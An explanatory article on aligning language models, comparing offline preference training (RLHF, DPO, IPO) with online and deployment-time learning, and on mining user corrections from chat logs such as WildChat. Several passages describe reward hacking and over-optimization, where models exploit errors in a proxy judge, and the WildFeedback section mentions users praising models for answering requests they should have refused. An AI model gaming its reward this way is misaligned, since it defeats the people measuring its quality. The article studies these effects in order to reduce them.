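# Aligning language models from use during deployment, compared with offline preference training

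## What offline, online and continual alignment change in a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training sets them. Alignment is the part of training that makes the output fit what people want, such as answering the question, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Companies do most alignment before release through offline preference training, which uses a fixed set of compared responses collected beforehand. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model, so a user's correction becomes part of the conversation but doesn't change the weights.

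The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reduces a model's life cycle to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Some developers have begun to stop freezing the model and instead update its weights every few hours or every night with signals from real use, which is called learning during deployment. Whether this serves users better than training on a good offline dataset, or than adding notes and prompts around a fixed model, depends first on what each method changes.

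### Training before release

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Afterwards it can continue a passage but is poor at answering a user. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain and an internet gambling law.

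Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of this by imitation. Developers collect prompts and good responses, then train the model to assign those responses high probability, token by token. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that the loss (the number that training reduces) counts only the tokens of the response, not the prompt. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 such examples, while Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million.

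Imitation requires someone to write the right answer, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from those choices. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model refitted to output a single score $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The score has to predict the judges' choices through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

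$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

The language model then writes responses to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards responses that score well. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage. What the training maximizes is

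$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. To compute it, one takes responses that $\pi$ writes and averages the logarithm of $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as $\pi$ favours text that the old model would hardly ever have produced. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A model that may wander anywhere will sooner or later find text that scores well and that nobody likes, which is a form of reward hacking. A large $\beta$ holds the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it chase the score.

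### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a second model and a loop in which the first one keeps generating text. Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that preference training can do without either. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible model takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Turned around, this means that anyone who knows the two models' probabilities can work out the reward:

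$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a constant that depends only on } x$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)\right]$$

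The first fraction in the loss compares the chosen response's probability now with its probability before training, and its logarithm is positive if training has made that response likelier. The second fraction does the same for the rejected response. The difference between the two logarithms, scaled by $\beta$, measures how much more training has favored the chosen response than the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns this into the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response, as the real judge did. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is close to one, and $\mathbb{E}$ with its subscript means an average over the dataset $D$.

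Before the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the lead is 0.5, the probability 0.62 and the loss 0.47. Each update is also weighted by how wrong the model still is about the pair. For this pair the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38, so it now affects training less than pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

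The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability drops more. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability moves to responses that are not in the data, but it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

The DPO formula doesn't depend on what the model would currently write, so the pairs in $D$ can be on-policy data, meaning responses from the version of the model being trained, or off-policy data, meaning responses from an older version or another model. Tülu 3 reports that its data mix needed some responses from the model itself. Training also worked for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, with chosen responses from a large Qwen model and rejected responses from a tiny one.

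### Three meanings of "online"

Researchers call training "online" in three different situations. In the most common, the current model writes the responses and a fixed reward model judges them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define the term by $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. At $s=1$ the newest weights write every response, and the training is fully online. If $s$ is infinite, the model as it was before training writes every response, and the training is offline. The team at Meta also tried 5, 10 and 100. Offline DPO performed worse, and the next section discusses the gap. For instruction following, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. An off-the-shelf reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the new answers,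 which the people who wrote the prompts never saw.

"Online" can also mean that developers gather fresh judgments during training. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues that started modern RLHF, people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games, and the researchers kept updating the reward predictor with these choices as the program trained. Language model developers do something similar in rounds. They train the model, collect new comparisons of its responses, and train it again. New human information does reach the model this way, but it comes from paid annotators before release.

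In the remaining sense, real users supply the training signal after release. They accept, edit or reject suggestions, or complain, and the developer uses those reactions to update the model's weights.

Results about training on model-written responses scored by a fixed judge are often mistaken for results about learning from users. An experiment in which "online" DPO outperforms offline DPO supports letting the model write its own training responses, but it is not evidence that user feedback is a good training signal. A fixed judge also adds no new information about the world. If a function in a programming library is renamed after developers have trained the reward model, the reward model may keep scoring the old name higher, however recent the responses are. Training on user signals can also be offline. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from a fixed log of interactions,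 each consisting of a task, the assistant's response and the user's next message. Real users supplied every signal, but all the responses were written before training began.

### The policy layer

The policy layer consists of the prompts, rules, memories and filters between a user and the model's weights. Companies write a system prompt containing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They also store memories about a user and insert them into later chats, look up documents, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. The policy layer changes what the model receives or what the user sees, but not the weights.

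The policy layer is everything except the model itself, and "policy" here has its everyday meaning of an organization's rules. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a policy is the function that assigns a probability to every action in every situation. For a language model, the action is a response and the policy is the model, written $\pi$ in the formulas above.

Users often cannot tell whether a model's weights or its system prompt has changed. On 22 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at matching its tone to the context. Preference training is often used to adjust tone, but OpenAI labelled this change a system prompt update.

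### One correction, four destinations

Suppose a coding assistant finishes training in January. In March, the maintainers of a data library rename the function `load_table` to `read_table`. In June, a user asks for a script, the assistant writes `load_table`, the script crashes, and the user replies that the function is now called `read_table`. This correction can go to four places.

The user's correction always goes into the current context, the text that the model reads before each response. The assistant apologizes and uses the new name, quite possibly for the rest of the session. Only this user benefits, and only until the conversation ends or grows so long that the model no longer reads the message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that the improvement disappears when the feedback is removed. The user can easily undo the change by editing the message or opening a new chat.

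The software around the model may also save a note, such as "this project uses `read_table`", and add it to the context of later chats. Claude's memory works roughly this way. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the system keeps chat information in a separate database, which the model can consult much like an attached file. A saved note helps the user, or a team that shares it, as long as it exists and the software finds it at the right moment. Anyone with access can delete it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from corrections this way while their weights stay frozen. A later section covers how well this works.

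The developer can instead log the exchange for the next training dataset. In DPO's terms, the user has supplied the prompt $x$ and marked the old answer as the rejected response $y_r$, but a person or a model still has to write a full script with the right name to serve as $y_c$. Training then raises the probability of the new name relative to the old. Everyone who uses the next release benefits, but they may wait months for it, and the user who complained will keep getting `load_table` in every new chat until then. The change lasts as long as that model stays in service, and longer if the example stays in the training data for its successors. Before training, the developer can undo it by deleting one line from a file. After training, the developer must either retrain without the example or go back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the weights.

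Finally, the developer can compute an update from the correction right away and change the weights of the model in use. If all users share those weights, the new name reaches everyone within minutes or hours, including programmers who still run the old version of the library, for whom `load_table` was correct. A correction is usually right only under certain conditions, and the update isn't limited to those conditions unless the training data specify them.

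A developer can limit the reach of a correction with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter consists of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of width 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4% of that. A company could keep one adapter for each customer and load it on demand, so only the customer who made the correction gets the new behaviour.

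An immediate update lasts until later training overwrites it, and no one can predict when that will happen. If the update is stored in its own adapter, the developer can remove it by unloading the adapter. Removing it from shared weights is hard. Restoring an earlier checkpoint also discards everything the model has learned since, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers that no one yet knows how to reliably remove a single learned pattern from the weights. The developer can train the model to do the opposite, but that is another update with its own side effects.

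### How the main assistants change in late 2026

The big public assistants use the first three destinations. Anthropic is the most explicit about this. Its *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID stands for one snapshot with fixed weights and configuration, and that an updated version gets a new ID. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. This policy covers the IDs that developers use to call the models from their own programs.

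OpenAI also uses dated releases. Its *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, all for the Work and Codex parts of the product. GPT-6 reached ordinary chat on 7 October. But a model name in ChatGPT is a weaker guarantee of an unchanged model than an Anthropic model ID is. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant under the same name to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The announcement describes only the effect, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the weights or a prompt. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can choose a fixed version or a name that moves between versions. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version, while the name `chat-latest` follows whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*,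 that name last moved on 24 June 2026 or later.

Google's wording is a little softer: it tells developers that stable Gemini models "usually don't change". Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists these models with their release and retirement dates. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, was released on 19 May 2026.

User feedback can still reach the weights. A thumbs-up doesn't change the model during the chat, but it may influence a later version. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in early March 2026, it credited user feedback for the improvements in tone and relevance. Periodic releases also let developers return to an earlier version. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

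Learning during deployment therefore differs more in how routinely and quickly the developer updates the model than in whose data the developer uses. Lawfare observed in early 2026 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. It contrasted this with Cursor, a code editor company that updates Tab, its model for suggesting code, several times a day. Each update still replaces one checkpoint with another, as a periodic release does. But if a renamed function confuses enough programmers in the morning, the model could, in principle, have learned the change by the evening.

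## Google DeepMind's comparison of offline and online preference training

Retraining a model every few hours only makes sense if the model can learn something from its new responses that it can't learn from a stored dataset. In 2024 that was in doubt, because offline training with DPO took little compute and good open models relied on it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches at Google DeepMind using the same preference data for both. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets. Researchers have since debated why it did better and how much of its advantage a method that uses less compute can keep.

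### One loss, two sources of responses

The usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF needs fresh responses by design, so it has no clean offline version. The team therefore used IPO (identity policy optimization), a relative of DPO that accepts responses from any source:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

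As in DPO, the difference between the two logarithms is the chosen response's lead. DPO always favors a bigger lead, though less strongly as the lead grows. IPO instead sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalizes the squared distance from it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the team's standard setting, the target is 5. Before training, the lead is zero and the loss is 25. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2, the lead is 3 and the loss is 4. A lead of 7 overshoots the target, so the loss is also 4 and the next update reduces the lead.

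In the offline arm, the pairs of responses came from the dataset. In the online arm, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a preference model compared the two and picked the one it estimated was better. Both arms used the same loss and starting model.

Having people judge every new response would have been too expensive, so the team used a model's preferences as the ground truth. They trained this "golden" preference model, which had 11 billion parameters, on the human comparisons and used it to relabel the whole dataset. The offline arm trained a language model with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model of the same size, then used that to judge the responses its language model wrote. In the final test, the golden model compared each language model's responses to 2,048 prompts with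 those of a fixed opponent, which, unlike either arm, had been trained online with the golden model itself.

The datasets were OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots. Online training uses more computing power, and the researchers didn't try to equalize that. Instead, they compared each method's gains at the same KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far training had moved the model.

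In both arms, the win rate under the golden judge rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model increased. The early gains were real improvements, but further training exploited errors in the proxy judge or quirks of the finite dataset. Researchers call this over-optimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. At the same KL divergence, the online models generally did better. The gap in peak win rate was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for the other two datasets. Poor tuning of the offline arm probably doesn't explain the gap, because the team tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for that arm and kept one fixed setting for the online arm.

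### Five explanations for the gap

In most reinforcement learning, online training has an obvious advantage because the program tries something and the environment returns a true result. In this comparison, the online arm's judge was trained only on the offline arm's data. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for the gap.

One possible explanation for the online advantage was coverage, since an online run produces many more different responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, the team saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy judge's verdicts, and used the collection as an offline dataset. Training on it in the original order reproduces the online run, because the same model sees the same data in the same sequence. In random order, the data brought little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the result came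 much closer to the online one. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm. So the order matters more than the variety, because a pair helps most when the model is still likely to write responses like those in it.

The team also tested whether offline training did worse because its data was mediocre. They had a fully trained online model write new pairs, let the golden judge label them, and trained the offline arm on them for 20,000 steps. The resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model. This may be the most informative of the tests, because the offline arm received new information from the golden judge about very good responses and still made little use of it. In theory, offline IPO should produce a model that beats the one that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the dataset. A real dataset covers only a tiny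 part of what a model could write.

In a further experiment, pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an online model after 800 steps worked better than pairs from online models after 800 and 4,000 steps. Offline data seems to help more when it resembles what the model currently writes. This fits Tülu 3's need for some responses from the model itself.

The team also tested whether the loss caused the gap. IPO and DPO both contrast two responses, so the researchers tried a loss that trains the model to imitate only the chosen response. The gap remained on two of three datasets and disappeared on the third, Chatbot Arena. With this loss, training on shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage may explain the gap for imitation even if it doesn't for IPO.

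The gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly as the language models grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters, and the team could not tell whether it would ever close. All of these models were far from the best of their time.

### Better classifiers, worse writers

The remaining explanation was that the proxy judge is better than the offline model at telling good responses from bad ones. A model trained with IPO or DPO can also act as a judge, by preferring whichever of two responses has gained more probability since training began. The proxy judge was more accurate, at 70% to 90% on its training data, while the offline models peaked at about 70%. But a model's accuracy as a judge didn't predict the quality of its responses. The offline models agreed with the golden judge on 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs and the online models on slightly under half, yet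 the online models wrote better responses. Among the offline models, higher accuracy was barely associated with a higher win rate.

This is possible because in IPO, as Lambert describes for DPO, the chosen response's lead over the rejected one can grow even while both become less probable. In the experiments, the dataset's chosen responses lost probability in every arm, most of all in offline training. A model can get very good at ranking two texts it would never write, with little effect on the texts it does write. In online training, the current model is likely to produce both responses, so moving probability from one to the other directly changes its output. The responses also keep changing as the model learns, so it never trains on a fixed set of pairs long enough to become good at classifying them.

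Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing preference data through a reward model can only lose information about what people want, and that a language model's own responses don't add any. They proved that online and offline training should give the same result under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the language model can express exactly the same set of preferences.

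Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that the gap arises in practice because judging an output is often simpler than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, and a rule for recognizing a good summary may be easier to learn from limited data than a way of writing one. Online training first learns the simple rule, then searches only among models that score well under it. Offline training searches among all the models that fit the data, including many that correspond to no simple rule. The researchers found evidence against several rival explanations, but they claim only that theirs has the least evidence against it, not that they have proved it.

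In Google DeepMind's experiment, the gap between online and offline training reflected only a difference in whose responses the judge evaluated. The golden judge provided no further information to the online arm after relabelling the dataset, and no person saw any new responses. Like other results with a fixed judge, this one isn't evidence about learning from users.

### How fresh the responses need to be

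Fully online training is slow because the model has to write new responses after every update. The semi-online experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, measured how much of this work is necessary. All arms started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same reward model to score responses. Even the offline arm used responses that this model had written before training. The arms therefore differed only in how often the model that wrote the responses was updated.

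The results below come from two tests of instruction following, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each judged by two versions of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates in percent, adjusted for length.

| Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh (offline) | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
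| 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

With a refresh every ten updates, the model closed about 95% of the gap between offline and online training on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge. Results in two of the other columns were similar, but on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o the model closed only about 40% of the gap and needed a refresh every five updates to get close to the online result. In mathematics, where a program checks the answers, a refresh every 100 updates was enough to match online training. Accuracy on the Math500 test was 53.7% offline, 58.9% with this schedule and 58.7% fully online. Refreshing that rarely made training on open-ended requests too unstable.

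A model in a product can therefore lag a little behind the one in training without losing much performance. But the experiment measures the lag in updates, not hours, so it doesn't show whether retraining once a day is often enough. That depends on how much the model changes in a day, which also matters for Cursor's coding models, discussed later.

The model still over-optimized when trained on fresh responses. The reward model scored long answers higher, so the answers grew longer, and the researchers had to correct for length when choosing a checkpoint. Online training on only chat requests also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, a form of forgetting discussed in a later section.

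### Distilling the judge into offline training

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (September 2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose a method that aims to use a separate preference model without new responses. They argue that much of the advantage of online training comes from having that separate model. In one test, they flipped preference labels at random. A language model trained with DPO could memorize the flipped labels, while a preference model built on the same network could not. This fits the idea that a separate preference model learns a simpler rule.

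Their method, DP3O, first trains a preference model on the offline data. The model then estimates, for every pair in the dataset, the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response really is better. DPO treats every label as certain and so aims at a probability of 1. DP3O aims at

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far to trust the original label. Suppose the preference model gives the chosen response a 70% chance and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The target is then 0.85. As long as the language model's own preference for the chosen response is below 0.85, training strengthens it, and above 0.85 training weakens it. A close call therefore moves the model less than a clear one, and the model never has to write anything during training.

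The researchers compared DP3O with DPO and with iterative DPO, in which the model wrote new responses in three rounds and the preference model judged them. All three methods trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The average win rate was 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO. DP3O thus closed about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO in win rate, and about a third in reward gain. The abstract's description of the result as "comparable to iterative DPO" is generous, but DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO.

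The remaining half is consistent with the semi-online experiments, where a separate reward model had labelled the offline arm's data too, yet that arm still finished 30 points behind on AlpacaEval. A separate judge and fresh responses both seem to matter.

The ranking changed when the labels were unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, DP3O won 59.6% of comparisons and iterative DPO won 54.4%. When they flipped 45%, DP3O fell to 39.9% and iterative DPO to 11.3%, far below ordinary DPO at 37.6%. Iterative DPO treats the preference model's label for each new pair as certain, so a badly trained preference model does more damage with every round. This is a risk when training a preference model on users' reactions, which can be very noisy.

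### New judgments for new responses

The judge described so far was not updated once training began. Some developers collect new human comparisons between rounds of training, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama models as models trained this way. Collecting them at every update would require an enormous number of annotators.

An early alternative was to have a large language model choose between responses. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 this way. At each step, it wrote two responses to each prompt, the large version of PaLM 2 chose the better one, and the small model was updated with DPO. On summarization, human raters preferred the online model to an offline DPO model trained on human preferences in 64% of cases and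 preferred the offline model in 8%, with ties in the rest. With IPO in place of DPO, the figures were 65% and 4%.

Much of the online model's advantage came from the quality of the judge. When the judge was as small as the model in training, the online model won only 36% of automated comparisons with the offline one. Online DPO judged by a fixed reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO judged by PaLM 2. Guo and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the responses grew less like those it was trained on, though the large PaLM 2 may also be a better judge.

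One advantage of using a language model as the judge is that developers can change its instructions. When the researchers asked the judge to prefer "helpful and very short" responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, with some loss of quality. In principle, a developer could also tell the judge that `load_table` is now called `read_table`, and the next updates would follow the new rule, but someone would first have to notice the change and add it to the instructions.

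The team also considered replacing the judge with real users, but found the amount of data required discouraging. The model needed about 2,000 updates of 128 examples each, or 256,000 examples, to change visibly, which is far more than one person could supply.

More recently, Asghari, Chute and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion weights in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 new comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their best method matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. In this method, the language model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and a hundred small networks attached to the reward model estimated which response would win in each possible pair. The method then selected the pair on which the networks disagreed most for comparison. For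 a question about the sentiment of a comment, comparing "positive" with "Neutral." is informative, while comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." is useless.

The paper also extrapolates from its measured curves to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated all the human choices and also judged the final results. Real users would be less consistent, and even 20,000 comparisons is a lot to ask of one person.

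### Expert feedback after over-optimization

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) deliberately train a model against a cheap proxy judge until it over-optimizes, meaning that an expert's scores begin to fall even though the proxy's may still be rising. They then pause training, collect the expert's written feedback on the model's latest responses, and use it to improve the proxy before resuming. In this version, they check with the expert after every 50 training updates, because a model that has learned to exploit its judge is hard to repair. Another version updates the proxy at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the decline.

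The researchers tried this on two tasks with no checkable answer. Qwen3-8B, an open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed them. In both cases, the proxy judge started as a copy of the model being trained. The researchers also trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert reviews and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each of the other methods achieved, and how much each reduced the number of expert reviews.

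| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy judge without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Better prompts for the model, weights unchanged | 0% | 25% |
| Proxy with rubrics based on expert feedback | up to 35%, 50 times fewer reviews | about 35%, 30 times fewer reviews |
| Proxy fine-tuned on expert feedback | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer reviews | 100%, 10 times fewer reviews |

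With more expert reviews, but still only a third of the full number, the fine-tuned proxy also reached 100% for stories. A rubric, a written guide for the judge, was much less effective. It helped in the first round but hardly at all after that, and for Haiku it was no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. In these two tasks, changing only the prompts of the model itself was also much less effective than changing its weights, which matters for the comparison with memories and other parts of the policy layer.

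The expert's written feedback was more useful than its scores. When Ye and Benton trained the proxy for stories on the scores alone, the model over-optimized against it within 200 updates in every round, even with as much data as the version that used the most. A score only rates a story, say at 60 points, while written feedback can also identify a flaw such as a predictable ending. In another test, the proxy learned as much from the written feedback alone as from the feedback and scores together. When the feedback went into the judge's prompt, choosing which responses to send to the expert worked no better than picking them at random. This differs from the result of Asghari and colleagues, but a prompt holds only five or ten examples, so there was less to gain from choosing them.

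The experiments cover two tasks, with only one or two runs per method. The expert was a language model that wrote a detailed review whenever the researchers asked for one. A user who complains about a response also gives feedback in words without a score, but the complaint may be one line long, and most unhappy users don't explain why they are unhappy.

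## WildFeedback and what offline datasets miss in user corrections

WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations from which Lanchantin and colleagues took their prompts, also records what users wrote after each answer. Many complained that the answer was wrong, too short or in the wrong style. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned these complaints into a preference dataset for offline training. How much of this feedback such a dataset can recover depends on why ordinary preference datasets miss it.

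### Why corrections escape the dataset

The most obvious reason is timing. No annotator could have told the coding assistant about `read_table`, because the function got that name only after training ended. Retraining more often removes most of this delay, as long as each round includes recent chats.

Corrections also come in the wrong form for DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A complaint supplies only the rejected response, so a developer who retrains every night has to find a preferred one every night. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, used KTO, which accepts single responses marked good or bad, because the feedback they collected didn't come in pairs. But if a user complained that a script called a function by the wrong name, a model trained with KTO would learn that the script was bad,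 not what the function is called.

Annotators may also never see the kind of task that the user was working on. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, scored the variety of requests in several datasets by how much they differ in meaning. WildChat scored 0.865, HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, 0.848, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data 0.751. A good annotated dataset can therefore cover nearly as wide a range of topics as WildChat. But corrections often come late in a conversation. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages in WildChat retry an earlier request and include some feedback. Retraining more often helps only if the new data comes from such conversations, because more annotation of the same kind will miss the same tasks.

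Many corrections apply only to the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. They used a language model to sort feedback from real chats by whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone, and a human annotator who reviewed 165 of the classifications agreed with 86% of them. Retraining more often makes this problem worse, because a mistaken default, such as making every pasta recipe vegan, reaches everyone sooner. A note in memory, a separate adapter or a description of the user in the prompt can limit the correction to the user who made it.

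The developer may also have no right to use the conversation. WildChat's creators gave people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. They used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and hashed IP addresses. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could still work out which conversations came from the same user. Jin and colleagues did group the chats by user to summarize each person's preferences, which some users may not have expected when they agreed to share them. If a company has promised not to train on a customer's code, that promise still applies when it retrains its model every night. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) adds that language models can memorize and leak training data, and that users should know when their edits may serve as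 training data.

### How often users correct a chatbot

To find out how common such feedback is, Don-Yehiya and colleagues read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 different models. After removing offensive and non-English ones, they found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. The 101 remarks fell into five groups:

| What the user did | Number |
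|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out a mistake and said how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out a mistake only | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

Fewer than one in five remarks were as informative as the message about `read_table`. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify messages, and counted these instead of conversations. In WildChat, 26.5% of user messages were new attempts with feedback and only 1.25% were praise.

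Finding this feedback automatically is harder. The open model Mixtral flagged 134 remarks in the hand-labelled conversations, but only 58 were correct, and it missed 43 others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues still ran it on the whole collection and obtained 173,859 examples, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. They then trained Mistral 7B on about 8,400 responses that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untuned model's in 78% of cases. Training on the same number of random chats gave 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on chats, whether or not users had praised the responses.

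Praise can also be a misleading training signal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused.

### How WildFeedback builds its pairs

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o check the 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn for nine signs of user satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.

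Four experts checked this step on 50 conversations totaling more than 500 messages. When GPT-4o flagged a message as dissatisfied, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their Cohen's kappa for dissatisfaction was 0.54, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Half of the complaints they labelled were requests for a revision, and 19% concerned factual errors.

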